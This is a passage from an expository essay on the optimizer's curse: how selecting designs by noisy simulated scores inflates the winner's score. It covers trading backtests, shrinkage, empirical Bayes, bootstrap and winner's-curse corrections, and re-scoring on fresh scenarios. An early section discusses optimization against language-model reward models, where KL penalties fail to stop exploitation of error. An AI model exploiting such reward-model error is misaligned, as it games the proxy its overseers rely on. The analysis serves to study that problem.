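Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a tail thinner than any exponential, as a normal tail is, then the average true value of the designs that pass grows without limit as $t$ rises. This requires the true value to have a finite mean and no upper limit. If the true value has the heavy tail and the error has the thin one, exchanging $V$ and $X$ in the first theorem shows that the average error of the designs that pass returns to zero.

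Even when errors have thin tails, stronger selection can stop raising the average true value if the errors aren't independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are standard normal. Designs with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other designs have no error, so every design's score is unbiased. A design with a true value above 6 comes up about once in a billion draws, while a design from the middle group scores above 6 through error about once in 800 draws. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value of the passing designs tends to 0 as the threshold rises, but it tends to 1, because the better designs in the middle group need slightly smaller errors to pass. Their conclusion still holds, since the average can't rise above a fixed limit however high the threshold goes.

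Keeping the search close to ordinary designs may not stop the shortfall from growing. Developers of language models do something similar when they penalize a model for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of outputs. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty doesn't help if the scores of ordinary outputs have a heavy tail. A model can behave almost exactly as before but produce outputs scoring above some huge $t$ with probability about $c/t$. This raises its average score by about $c$, while the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

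Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models on random strings of text, and one of them on 16,000 texts written by a language model as well. The scores mostly looked thin-tailed, though one set of results was ambiguous. Earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that heavy optimization against a reward model eventually made the outputs worse. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors and true values aren't independent. If so, heavy tails may be a less common cause of trouble than errors that depend on the kind of design being scored. I know of no reason to expect engineering simulators to be safer in this respect, and a validation set of ordinary size can't show whether they are.

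### Searches that learn from the scores

In most design loops, earlier scores guide the choice of later candidates, so the number of candidates is not a good measure of search strength.

Suppose a design consists of 100 yes-or-no choices. Each choice adds or subtracts a small fixed amount of true value and, separately, a fixed amount of error. Both amounts vary across choices with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over randomly chosen designs, true value and error then each have a standard deviation of about 1, as in the middle rows of the table of merit and error.

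A simple search starts from any design, reverses one choice at a time and keeps each change that raises the score. After 101 simulations, it has found the highest-scoring of all $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) designs. That design's expected score is 11.3, of which 5.6 is merit and 5.6 is error. The best of a million random designs would score about 6.9, of which 3.4 is merit and 3.4 is error. Random drawing would need something like $10^{30}$ draws to be likely to find the same design as the search.

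This works because the search tests each choice separately and keeps the favourable ones, whether the advantage comes from merit or error, so it doesn't need 100 lucky choices to occur together. The same problem affects the plans that Gelman and his co-authors studied, which were made up of many two-way choices. In this example the directed search still produces a better design than random sampling, but half of its score is error. The formula for independent candidates, applied to the search's 101 simulations, gives an expected top score of about 3.6, less than a third of the score the search reaches.

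In real simulators, the effect of one choice can depend on the others. A search can then get stuck at a design that no single change improves, even though better designs exist.

Kwa and colleagues ran a directed search on one of their reward models because random sampling explores the extreme tail poorly. Over 1,000 rounds, an algorithm edited a text to raise its score. The language model they used for comparison would produce the resulting text about once in $10^{582}$ attempts, yet its score was only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs. So a directed search can go far beyond what sampling would reach and still not find a very large error, though the size of the error it finds depends on the simulator.

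### Evidence from trading strategies

Some of the best field evidence comes from finance, because investment firms also select designs by simulation. A trading strategy is a set of rules for buying and selling. One popular rule is to hold a stock whenever its average price over a short recent period is above its average over a longer one, and the designer chooses the two periods. Analysts test such rules with a *backtest*, which computes what the strategy would have earned on past prices. The usual score is the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return in excess of a safe asset's return, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return and generally stated per year.

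A backtest covers a limited number of years, so part of its score is due to chance. For a worthless strategy, the yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from $y$ years of data has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{y}$. The best of $N$ independent worthless strategies should therefore show a Sharpe ratio of about $e_N/\sqrt{y}$. Bailey and colleagues calculate that, with five years of data, testing just 45 worthless strategies is enough to expect a best Sharpe ratio of 1.

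Solving the formula for the length of history shows how much is needed to keep the best of many worthless strategies below a given Sharpe ratio on average. For a ratio of 1, a thousand versions require about 10.5 years and a million require about 24. Versions of one strategy usually resemble each other, so most real searches need less history than this. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating statistically how many independent trials the versions amount to.

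Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, compared backtests with later performance for 888 trading algorithms from Quantopian, a platform where the public could write and test them. Each algorithm had at least six months of market data from after its author had finished it. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests an author had run on an algorithm, the larger the gap was between its backtested and later performance.

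The theory predicts the link with the number of backtests, but the link is a correlation, and people who run many backtests may also start with weaker ideas or write more complicated strategies. The backtests did badly, but not as badly as the 2.5% figure suggests, because six months of trading is a very noisy reference evaluation. Over that period the yearly Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. If the true ratios of the algorithms had a standard deviation of 0.5, even perfect knowledge of them would explain only about 11% of the variation in the measured ratios.

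Professional strategies show a similar drop. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018), a post on the investment firm Alpha Architect's research blog, describes a study of 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and promoted. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and live trading, and only 18 strategies did as well live as in the backtest. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live periods 4.6 years, so short records can't easily explain the result.

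Selection probably isn't the whole explanation either. With 10.7 years of data, a bank would need to try about 1,100 independent worthless strategies to expect a best Sharpe ratio of 1. Banks may well try that many, but markets also change, and a profitable strategy can stop working when other investors copy it. The study doesn't separate these causes, and its figures, unlike Wiecki and colleagues' data, don't show how extensively each bank searched.

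### Correcting for the number of trials

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction that takes the number of trials into account. It compares the winning Sharpe ratio with what the best of $N$ worthless strategies would be expected to show. If $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials, this benchmark is

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\;e_N .$$

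The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left( \frac{(\widehat{SR}-SR_0)\,\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3\,\widehat{SR}+\tfrac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\,\widehat{SR}^{\,2}}} \right),$$

where $\widehat{SR}$ is the winner's Sharpe ratio per trading period and $T$ is the number of periods. The denominator allows for returns that aren't bell-shaped, through their skewness $\gamma_3$ and their kurtosis $\gamma_4$, a measure of how heavy the tails are. Despite its name, the result isn't a reduced Sharpe ratio but a level of confidence between 0 and 1.

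Suppose an analyst tests 100 versions of a strategy on five years of daily prices, and the best has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5. If it were the only version tested, that ratio would be 3.35 standard errors above zero, giving a confidence above 0.999 that the true ratio is positive. If the 100 ratios vary only as much as noise would cause, the benchmark, which is the best ratio expected from versions with no skill, is 2.51 standard errors, or a yearly ratio of 1.12. The best version exceeds this benchmark by only 0.84 standard errors, so its deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.80.

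Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* converts the Sharpe ratio into a test statistic, adjusts its *p*-value (the chance that a worthless strategy would do at least this well) for the number of tests, and converts the result back into a Sharpe ratio. In their example, the adjustment lowers the statistic from 3.0 to 2.0, which cuts the Sharpe ratio by a third. The simplest adjustment multiplies the *p*-value by the number of tests, and about 18 tests would produce a cut of this size. Harvey, Liu and Zhu counted at least 316 factors that researchers had tested as explanations of stock returns. With 316 tests, the same adjustment would reduce a statistic of 3.0 to almost zero.

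Many analysts still don't adjust for multiple testing. In *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) write that inference from Sharpe ratios is routinely flawed. Their guide *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* lists this failure to adjust as one of five common mistakes.

Applying these corrections to engineering designs requires a record of every trial, including abandoned ones. Even a complete record understates the selection if the search used feedback, as in the example of the design with 100 choices. The deflated Sharpe ratio can also overcorrect, because it treats all the variation among trials as noise. If half of that variance is real merit and the average strategy is worthless, a typical winner only just matches the benchmark, so its deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.5 even though half of its score is real.

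## Can the scores be corrected by shrinking them?

A designer who knows how much designs usually differ, and how large the simulator's errors are, can correct the scores so that the selected design's corrected score matches its actual performance on average. This correction, called *shrinkage*, pulls each score toward what is typical of similar designs, and pulls less reliable scores more strongly. The calculation is short, but designers often have to guess its inputs.

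### The calculation

Smith and Winkler proposed this remedy in their 2006 paper, and the blog post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes their description of it. The designer first specifies a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values before any simulation, and an error model, which describes how far scores tend to fall from true values. Bayes' rule combines these with the observed scores to give a *posterior*, the distribution of each true value given the scores. The designer then ranks the candidates by their posterior means instead of their raw scores.

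Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a design with score $s$, the probability of a true value $v$ is then proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(v-m)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-v)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The product is another bell curve in $v$. Its mean is an average of $m$ and $s$, weighted by $1/\tau^2$ and $1/\sigma^2$:

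$$\hat v \;=\; \frac{m/\tau^2 + s/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2+1/\sigma^2} \;=\; m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(s-m).$$

The fraction in front of $(s-m)$, called the *shrinkage factor*, is the same fraction that gave the share of real merit in the winner's lead over the average design. If errors are small compared with the real differences between designs, the factor is close to 1 and the correction barely changes the score. If errors are much larger than those differences, the factor is close to 0 and the corrected score is near $m$, whatever the simulator's result.

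If the designer of the five invented candidates believes that the average design is worth 74.6 and that errors are as large as the real differences, the shrinkage factor is one half. C's score falls from 84 to 79.3, and B's falls from 76 to 75.3. C still has the highest score, so regret is still 5, but disappointment drops from 9 to 4.3. Some disappointment remains because the correction is right only on average over many decisions, and C's error of +9 was larger than most.

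### Why the corrected winner doesn't disappoint on average

Let $k$ be the design that the designer picks after seeing the scores. Once the scores are known, $k$ and its posterior mean $\hat v_k$ are fixed numbers, and the average of the true value $v_k$ given those scores is $\hat v_k$ by definition. So

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat v_k - v_k] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat v_k - \mathbb{E}[v_k \mid \text{scores}]\big] \;=\; 0 .$$

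*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives this proof and adds a result that Smith and Winkler don't address explicitly. The expected true value of any pick equals its expected posterior mean, so a designer who chooses the design with the highest posterior mean does at least as well on average as one who uses the same scores in any other way.

Picking the design with the highest shrunk score does not bring the optimizer's curse back. One reader who commented on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it should, because the adjustment only produces a new set of estimates. But shrunk scores are posterior means, which are right on average for a given set of scores, and the scores are what a designer knows when choosing. Raw scores are instead right on average for a given true value, which the designer doesn't know. The proof of the optimizer's curse requires this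 second condition, and shrunk scores fail it. With a factor of one half, for example, a design that is truly 3 points above average gets a corrected score only 1.5 points above average.

The proof holds however the designer chooses $k$ and doesn't use the number of candidates, so shrinkage, unlike the deflated Sharpe ratio, needs no count of trials. It also works for searches that use feedback, provided the prior is right and the search chooses new candidates using only the earlier scores.

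In the directed search over 100 yes-or-no choices, true value and error varied equally, so the shrinkage factor is one half. This reduces the average score of 11.3 to 5.6, which is exactly the chosen design's expected merit. When designs resemble each other, the full posterior generally also depends on the scores of similar designs, but that makes no difference in this example.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also raises a puzzle. If the prior is extremely wide, the shrinkage factor is almost 1 and posterior means are almost the same as raw scores, yet posterior means are supposed to be free of disappointment and raw scores aren't. The guarantee for posterior means assumes that true values vary as widely as the prior implies. If they do, the best design is usually far ahead of the others, so errors seldom change which design wins and raw scores cause hardly any disappointment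 either. If a designer adopts a very wide prior out of ignorance and the designs are quite similar, the scores get almost no correction and most of the original disappointment remains.

### When the correction changes the choice

If all scores are equally reliable and all candidates have the same prior, shrinkage moves every score toward $m$ by the same proportion. The order stays the same, so the designer builds the same design as before but expects less from it.

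Shrinking the scores can change the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and there are two candidates, one conventional and one exotic. The simulator predicts the conventional one well, but the exotic one is unlike anything in its training data.

| Design | Score | Error size σ | Shrinkage factor | Corrected score |
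|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Exotic | 6 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The conventional design is the better choice, although its score is half as high. Based on the two posteriors, the exotic design has about a 12% chance of being better. It would need a score above 12 to be the better choice.

Many engineers allow for optimistic predictions with a safety margin instead. Subtracting 2 points from both scores gives 1 and 4, and cutting both by a third gives 2 and 4, so the exotic design wins either way. A uniform margin can protect a manufacturer from promising too much, but it never changes the ranking, so it can't reduce regret.

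A margin that depends on the reliability of each score can do so. If the engineers subtract a fixed multiple of $\sigma$ from each score, the conventional design moves ahead once the multiple exceeds 2. But this lowers every score, while shrinkage raises scores that are below average. Shrinkage changes an exotic design's score of −3 to −0.6, since most of its bad result is probably error as well. This matters when a team uses a crude simulator to screen out weak candidates early.

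### Where the prior comes from

A designer rarely knows $m$ in advance. A *hierarchical model* treats it as unknown and learns about it from the scores, so each score moves toward a weighted average of the designer's initial guess and the mean of all the scores. If the guess has a standard deviation of $\omega$ and there are $N$ independent candidates, the weight on the mean score is

$$\frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2 + (\tau^2+\sigma^2)/N}.$$

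With $\omega$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$ all equal to 1, this is 71% for five candidates and 98% for a hundred, so the initial guess has little effect when there are many candidates.

However, the mean score can also be wrong if all candidates share an error. Suppose again that the simulator's maker adds 10 points to every score in the invented table. The mean score rises to 84.6. With a factor of one half, C's corrected score rises to 89.3, although its true value is still 75.

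The designer also has to decide which designs count as similar. In the example of the two designs, both scores moved toward 0. If exotic designs form a separate group with a typical true value of 2, the exotic design's score of 6 moves toward 2 instead and becomes 2.8. This is higher than the conventional design's 2.4, so the choice depends on both the comparison group and the size of the error.

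*Empirical Bayes* methods estimate $\tau$ from the scores too. Berman and colleagues apply Smith and Winkler's correction this way. They compare the variation in the estimates to the variation that error alone would produce, and attribute the excess to real differences between the options.

A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* contains a good test case. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labeled with a number. The first is labeled 50 and holds exactly 50 coins. The label on each of the other nine is the number of coins inside plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. These labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, but each of the nine boxes holds 45 coins. Anyone who takes the box labeled 60 gets 15 fewer coins than the label indicates and 5 fewer than the first box holds.

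Empirical Bayes picks the exact box. The nine unreliable numbers have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5, and the dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5. That leaves 5.0 for real differences between the boxes, so the shrinkage factor is 5.0/71.5, or 0.07. The 60 shrinks to 49.4, slightly below the exact box's 50.

Nine numbers are few for estimating $\tau$. Berman and colleagues warn that the estimate is unreliable when there are few options, and that shrinking every score toward the overall mean can underrate an option that is far better than the rest. A design study usually has thousands of scores, which makes the estimate of $\tau$ more reliable, but shrinking can still underrate an exceptional design when the goal is to find a rare breakthrough.

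The methods described so far assume that true values follow a bell curve. The statistician Bradley Efron has used a formula that avoids this assumption, known as Tweedie's formula after Maurice Tweedie. If the errors are normal with a known standard deviation $\sigma$, and $f(s)$ is the density of the scores, then

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid s] \;=\; s + \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{ds}\ln f(s).$$

The function $f$ is an average of bell curves, each centred on a possible true value $v$. Differentiating one of these curves multiplies it by $(v-s)/\sigma^2$. So $f'(s)/f(s)$ is the average of $(v-s)/\sigma^2$ among designs that score $s$, and rearranging gives the formula.

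Near the top of a ranking, the number of designs falls as the score rises, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. If $\sigma$ is 1 and the number of designs halves with every half-point increase in score, the reduction is 1.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula gives the same answer as the shrinkage factor. But the designer has to estimate the slope at the very top of the ranking, where there are very few scores.

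A record of how earlier designs performed when built and tested is more informative, but subtracting its average shortfall from every new score is the wrong way to use it. *Naive Calibration*, which described the increasingly cautious entrepreneur, shows how large the resulting error can be. In its example, a project costs 0.4 and its return is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Her estimate of the return is exactly right with probability $p$, and otherwise it is a random number from the same range.

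If $p$ is one half, she ends up subtracting 0.13 from every estimate and accepting only projects with estimates above 0.53. The right correction moves each estimate halfway toward the average return of 0.5. A project with an estimate of 0.3 then has an expected return of 0.4, which just covers its cost, so she should accept every project with an estimate above 0.3. Although she rejects too many projects, she is still too optimistic about the most attractive ones. At an estimate of 0.9 she expects a return of 0.77, but the correct figure is 0.70.

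She could have found the right correction by plotting returns against estimates in her own records. She accepts projects on the estimate alone, so the average return at any estimate is the same among accepted projects as among all projects. A lab that has always chosen designs by their scores can make the same plot. But the plot will only cover the range of scores among designs the lab has built, and a stronger search will tend to produce scores beyond that range.

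### Corrections without a prior

Gelman recounts that he, Rogard and Lu used simulation to explore two corrections, hierarchical Bayes and the *parametric bootstrap*, in their 2007 paper on plans made up of many two-way choices.

A designer could correct the winner's score with a parametric bootstrap. The designer treats the scores as the true values, adds random errors of the usual size to them, picks the winner, and measures how far its new score exceeds its assumed true value. The designer repeats this many times and subtracts the average excess from the real winner's score.

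The bootstrap needs no prior, but in the normal model it corrects too little. With a thousand candidates and both standard deviations equal to 1, it lowers the top score from 4.58 to 2.71 on average, but the winner's true value averages 2.29. If all the candidates are equally good, it removes only 71% of the disappointment.

The bootstrap's correction is too small because scores vary more than true values do. Its simulated study treats the scores as true values, which exaggerates the differences between designs and makes it less likely to pick the wrong design than the real study was. Hierarchical Bayes avoids this by shrinking the scores first, though the designer has to assume a shape for the distribution of true values. It can also change which design wins, while the bootstrap only lowers the winner's estimated performance.

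Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) correct the winner's score using the fact that it beat its rivals. Their method, as Berman and colleagues explain it, treats the true values as fixed but unknown. A winning score must lie above the runner-up's, so if errors are independent and normal, its distribution is a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's score. The estimate is the true value for which the observed score would be the median of this truncated curve.

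The size of the correction depends heavily on how close the runner-up came. For a winning score of 3 and an error size of 1, the estimates are:

| Runner-up's score | Estimated true value of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.97 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2.9 | −3.8 |

The correction is tiny when the winner leads by a wide margin but absurdly large when the margin is narrow. If a very poor design happened to win, its score would probably be only just above the runner-up's, so a narrow win makes the method's estimate of the true value very low. Confidence intervals have the same problem and can become infinitely long.

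Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey therefore also propose a hybrid method, which rules out true values implausibly far from the score. With two candidates and the settings that Berman and colleagues use, it excludes true values more than about three error sizes below the winning score. The estimate in the last row of the table could not then fall below about 0.

### Which correction for which purpose

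Berman and colleagues compared these and other corrections in simulated A/B tests of two versions, with 20,000 repetitions for each setting. No method was best for every purpose. When the versions were equally or almost equally good, *cross-fitting* was best at avoiding overestimates of the winner. This method chooses a winner on one half of the data, estimates its value on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. When the gap between the versions was moderate, Bayesian shrinkage or no correction often gave the smallest squared error. For confidence intervals at moderate gaps, they recommend either the hybrid method or their own new procedure. When one version is clearly better, they recommend leaving the estimate uncorrected.

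To minimize regret, the firm should choose the version with the best average in the full data. Methods that choose on only half the data make more mistakes. Suppose two versions differ by half a standard deviation of the individual outcomes and each has fifty participants. By Berman and colleagues' formula, the chance of choosing the worse version is 0.6% with the full data and 3.9% with half of it.

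Both versions in these tests had the same number of participants and the same amount of noise, so shrinkage could do little to improve the choice. The result on regret should not carry over to a list that mixes conventional and exotic designs. Statisticians are still developing corrections for A/B tests, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proposes one.

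In an A/B test, the firm can also estimate the size of the error from the variation among participants, an estimate that a design study often lacks. Shrinkage needs this estimate, as do the parametric bootstrap and the method of Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, although the latter two don't need a prior. Cross-fitting can estimate the winner's value without knowing the size of the error, but it needs two independent estimates of each option.

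### The dispute over priors

Critics argue that shrinkage corrects a doubtful score with guesses that are also doubtful. A truly new kind of design may have no record from which to estimate a prior, and two reasonable engineers may choose priors that favor different designs. A precise formula can also make the result look better founded than it is. These critics conclude that the optimizer's curse has no general cure, and that looking for more evidence, comparing several models and using judgement is better than forcing every doubt into a probability distribution.

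The charity evaluator GiveWell acknowledges in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it doesn't know whether its adjustments for the optimizer's curse are correct, because checking them would require true values that it typically doesn't observe. It plans to rely more on sense checks, expert opinion and track records than on further modelling.

Defenders of shrinkage reply that nobody can avoid choosing a prior. Taking raw scores at face value amounts to assuming an infinitely wide prior, which few designers would defend. A rough guess at the width can be much better. The next table again uses a thousand equally reliable scores, with $\tau$ and $\sigma$ both equal to 1, but now the designer may be wrong about $\tau$.

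| Assumed τ | Corrected score of the winner | Its true value | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.3 | −1.4 |
| 1 (correct) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| infinite (raw scores) | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Shrinking the scores with $\tau$ set to half or twice its true value still leaves a smaller error than using the raw scores. Here the designer builds the same design in every row, so the wrong prior affects only that design's predicted performance.

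Mistakes about how reliable one design's score is compared with another's are more dangerous, because they affect which design is chosen. Suppose the designer underestimates $\sigma$ for the exotic design that scored 6. The true $\sigma$ is 2, so the design's expected true value is 1.2 whatever $\sigma$ the designer assumes.

| Assumed σ for the exotic design | Its corrected score | Design chosen | Expected disappointment |
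|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.2 | Conventional | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | Conventional | 0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | Exotic | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | Exotic | 3.6 |

When the assumed $\sigma$ falls below about 1.22, the designer switches to the exotic design, which is worth an expected 1.2 points less than the conventional one, and its predicted score is too high as well. The last row shows what happens if someone validates the simulator on conventional designs and assumes the same error size applies everywhere, which is an easy mistake to make. Overestimating $\sigma$ can also lead to a worse choice. If the exotic design's error size were really 1 and the designer assumed 2, the designer would reject a design worth 3.0 on average in favor of one worth 2.4.

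A designer who is unsure of $\sigma$ can put a prior on it too. If the error size is 1, only about one exotic design in 90,000 should score 6 or more, but if it is 2, about one in 270 should. So a score of 6 is evidence that the simulator has the larger error. If the designer initially considers the two error sizes equally likely, the score of 6 has a corrected value of 1.21, almost as low as if the error size were known to be 2. A score of 3 would have a corrected value of 0.86, so doubling the score raises the corrected value by only 0.35.

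This reasoning assumes that the true values of exotic designs have a standard deviation of 1. The critics' objection to that assumption is sound, and more calculation can't answer it. In the normal model, the spread of the scores depends only on the sum $\tau^2+\sigma^2$. Exotic designs with $\tau=2$ and $\sigma=1$ would therefore have exactly the same distribution of scores as those with $\tau=1$ and $\sigma=2$, and even a million scores couldn't distinguish the two cases. In the first case, the design that scored 6 has an expected true value of 4.8 and the designer should build it, while in the second its expected true value is 1.2. Trying several priors will show that the decision depends on which case holds, but settling that requires separate information about the error. For model error, that means reference evaluations of exotic designs.

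## Does running the simulation again remove the problem?

Running the selected design again on fresh random draws removes the part of its error that comes from sampling noise. It doesn't remove model error, because the new run uses the same physics, parameters and training data. Even after a thousand reruns, the average score can be very precise and still much too high.

To separate the two parts, let a design's *expected score* be the average that the simulator would give it over unlimited random draws. Then

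$$\text{simulated score} - \text{true value} = \underbrace{(\text{simulated score} - \text{expected score})}_{\text{sampling noise}} + \underbrace{(\text{expected score} - \text{true value})}_{\text{model error}} .$$

Errors from a coarse mesh belong in the second bracket here, since they also repeat on every run.

### Choosing on a sample of scenarios

Many simulators score a design by averaging its performance over random scenarios. Suppose half of all years have light winds and half have strong winds. Turbine A scores 10 in a light year and 0 in a strong one, and turbine B does the reverse, so both have an expected score of 5. A designer simulates both turbines over the same randomly drawn years and picks the one with the higher average.

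| Simulated years | Average score of the selected turbine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 7.50 |
| 4 | 6.88 |
| 100 | 5.40 |
| 10,000 | 5.04 |

With a single simulated year, one of the turbines always scores 10, so the winner looks twice as good as it is. Simulating more years shrinks the bias, but a hundred times as many years reduces it only by a factor of ten.

The bias is in the same direction for any set of designs. In every sample, the top average is at least as high as the average of whichever design has the best expected score. So over many samples

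$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \bar s_i\Big] \;\ge\; \max_i \,\mathbb{E}[\bar s_i],$$

where $\bar s_i$ is the average score of design $i$ over the sampled scenarios. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which concerns functions that curve upward. The average of such a function's values is never below its value at the average, and taking the maximum of several numbers is a function of this kind.

Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, proved that the expected bias never grows when the designer adds scenarios. The proof compares a sample of $n+1$ scenarios with the $n+1$ smaller samples that result from leaving out one scenario at a time. If $\bar s_{i,-j}$ is the average without scenario $j$, then

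$$\max_i \bar s_i \;=\; \max_i \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} \bar s_{i,-j} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} \max_i \bar s_{i,-j} .$$

The total on the right cannot be lower than the one on the left, because the right side uses the best design for each smaller sample, while the left side uses a single design for all of them. Each smaller sample contains $n$ scenarios, so the expected top average with $n+1$ scenarios is no higher than with $n$.

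### Scoring the winner again

Adding scenarios for every candidate can take a lot of computation. To estimate the expected score of only the selected design, the designer can run it on new scenarios and ignore the old score. The new scenarios did not affect the choice, so the average score on them is an unbiased estimate of the design's expected score. In the turbine example, this estimate averages 5, even if the designer chose based on one year.

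Running the simulation again only works if the random draws are new. Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and running the winning design with the old seed reproduces the old scenarios and the old score. The designer also has to discard the original result instead of pooling it with the new ones. If the original score came from 10 scenarios and the designer adds 90, a tenth of the original noise remains in the combined average.

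Scoring a shortlist of twenty designs again and reporting the best new score also loses the benefit. This selects a second time, from a shorter list and usually with less noise, so an unbiased estimate of the winner's performance requires a third set of draws.

Re-scoring the winner does not reduce regret, because the designer still builds the same design. To reduce regret, the designer must simulate the leading candidates on more scenarios before choosing one.

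### Correcting the score without new scenarios

Fresh scenarios are easy to get when a computer generates them. When scenarios come from records, such as past demand or market returns, a designer can hold some back for the final check, but that leaves less data for choosing a design. Cross-validation is a compromise that repeatedly optimizes on most of the data and tests the result on the rest, leaving out a different part each time.

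*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) proposes calculating the bias instead. The method generalizes the Akaike Information Criterion, a standard way to correct for overfitting when comparing statistical models. It estimates how far each data point moved the decision, and how much that movement improved the result on that same point.

For a single setting chosen to minimize average cost over $n$ records, with no constraints, the corrected cost is

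$$\text{average cost on the data} \;+\; \frac{\text{average squared slope}}{n \times \text{average curvature}} .$$

The slope is the derivative of one record's cost with respect to the setting, at the chosen value. A steep slope means the record pulled the setting strongly toward that record's optimum, but the setting hardly moved in response if the curvature was high.

Suppose an engineer chooses a setting to match a load that varies from day to day with a variance of 100, and wants to minimize the average squared mismatch. The engineer has ten days of records, and the best setting for those days is their mean. With this setting, the squared mismatch averages 90 on the ten recorded days and 110 on new days. The ideal setting would average 100, so half of the 20-point disappointment is regret and the other half is the bias described by Jensen's inequality.

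In this example the average squared slope is four times the average cost on the data, so it averages 360, and the curvature is 2. The correction therefore averages 360/(10 × 2) = 18, which raises the estimate from 90 to 108. Five-fold cross-validation, which optimizes on eight days at a time, gives 112.5 on average. This is too high because eight days produce a worse setting than ten. Leaving out one day at a time gives 111.1 but requires ten optimizations.

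Iyengar and colleagues tested the method by choosing how cautious the optimization should be for a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations. The uncorrected average underestimated the cost and five-fold cross-validation overestimated it, but the corrected estimate was close enough to identify the right degree of caution.

Their formula removes the largest term of the bias, which is proportional to $1/n$, and leaves smaller terms. It requires a known cost function and a decision that responds smoothly to the data, so linear problems must be smoothed first, and the formula doesn't suit a choice from a list of separate molecules. It also doesn't correct errors in the cost function. If a simulator with wrong physics computes the cost, the corrected figure contains the same model error as the uncorrected one.

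### Robots trained in randomized simulators

Roboticists can treat some model error as if it were sampling noise. A robot's control policy is the rule that turns its sensor readings into motor commands. Training the policy in simulation saves time and avoids wear and damage to the robot, but the simulator must be given values for masses, friction and delays that nobody knows exactly. In *domain randomization*, the computer draws these values at random many times and trains the policy to do well on average over the resulting simulators.

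Each random simulator is then a scenario, so a policy trained on a limited number of them has an inflated average score on them. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) calls this the *simulation optimization bias*. Its training method, SPOTA, increases the number of simulators until the policy's estimated shortfall from the best possible policy is small enough.

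In each round, SPOTA does the following:

1. It trains a candidate policy on a set of random simulators.
2. It draws several new sets of simulators and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. It runs the candidate and each reference policy on the simulators that the reference trained on, with the same starting positions and sensor noise for both.
4. It averages the differences in performance and computes an upper confidence limit for that average by resampling them.
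5. It stops if the limit is below a threshold that the user has set. Otherwise it starts again with more simulators.

The comparison favors the reference policies, so it tends to overstate the candidate's gap. If training finds the best policy for each set of simulators, Jensen's inequality implies that the reference policies' scores on their own simulators are on average at least as high as the best achievable expected score. The candidate is scored on new simulators, so its score is unbiased. On average, the estimated gap therefore equals the true gap plus the simulation optimization bias.

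Operations researchers had already used similar comparisons. *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (Bayraksan and Morton, 2005) describes a procedure that solves about 30 optimization problems to get a confidence interval for the gap. Such methods had applied to convex problems, where the reference solutions are sure to be optimal. Robot training has no such guarantee, so a candidate sometimes beats its reference. When that happens, SPOTA substitutes a better reference policy if it has one and otherwise counts the gap as zero.

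Muratore and colleagues tried the policies on two real machines without further training. One tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the other moves a cart to balance a pole. Policies trained on a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, had solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed all but two of the ball trials and every pole trial. Policies trained on randomized simulators succeeded in most cases.

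Those successful policies included some from EPOpt, an older method that also randomizes the simulators but has no stopping rule based on the gap. So the tests are good evidence for randomization, but they don't show that SPOTA's limit is accurate. Checking the limit would require knowing how well the best possible policy performs.

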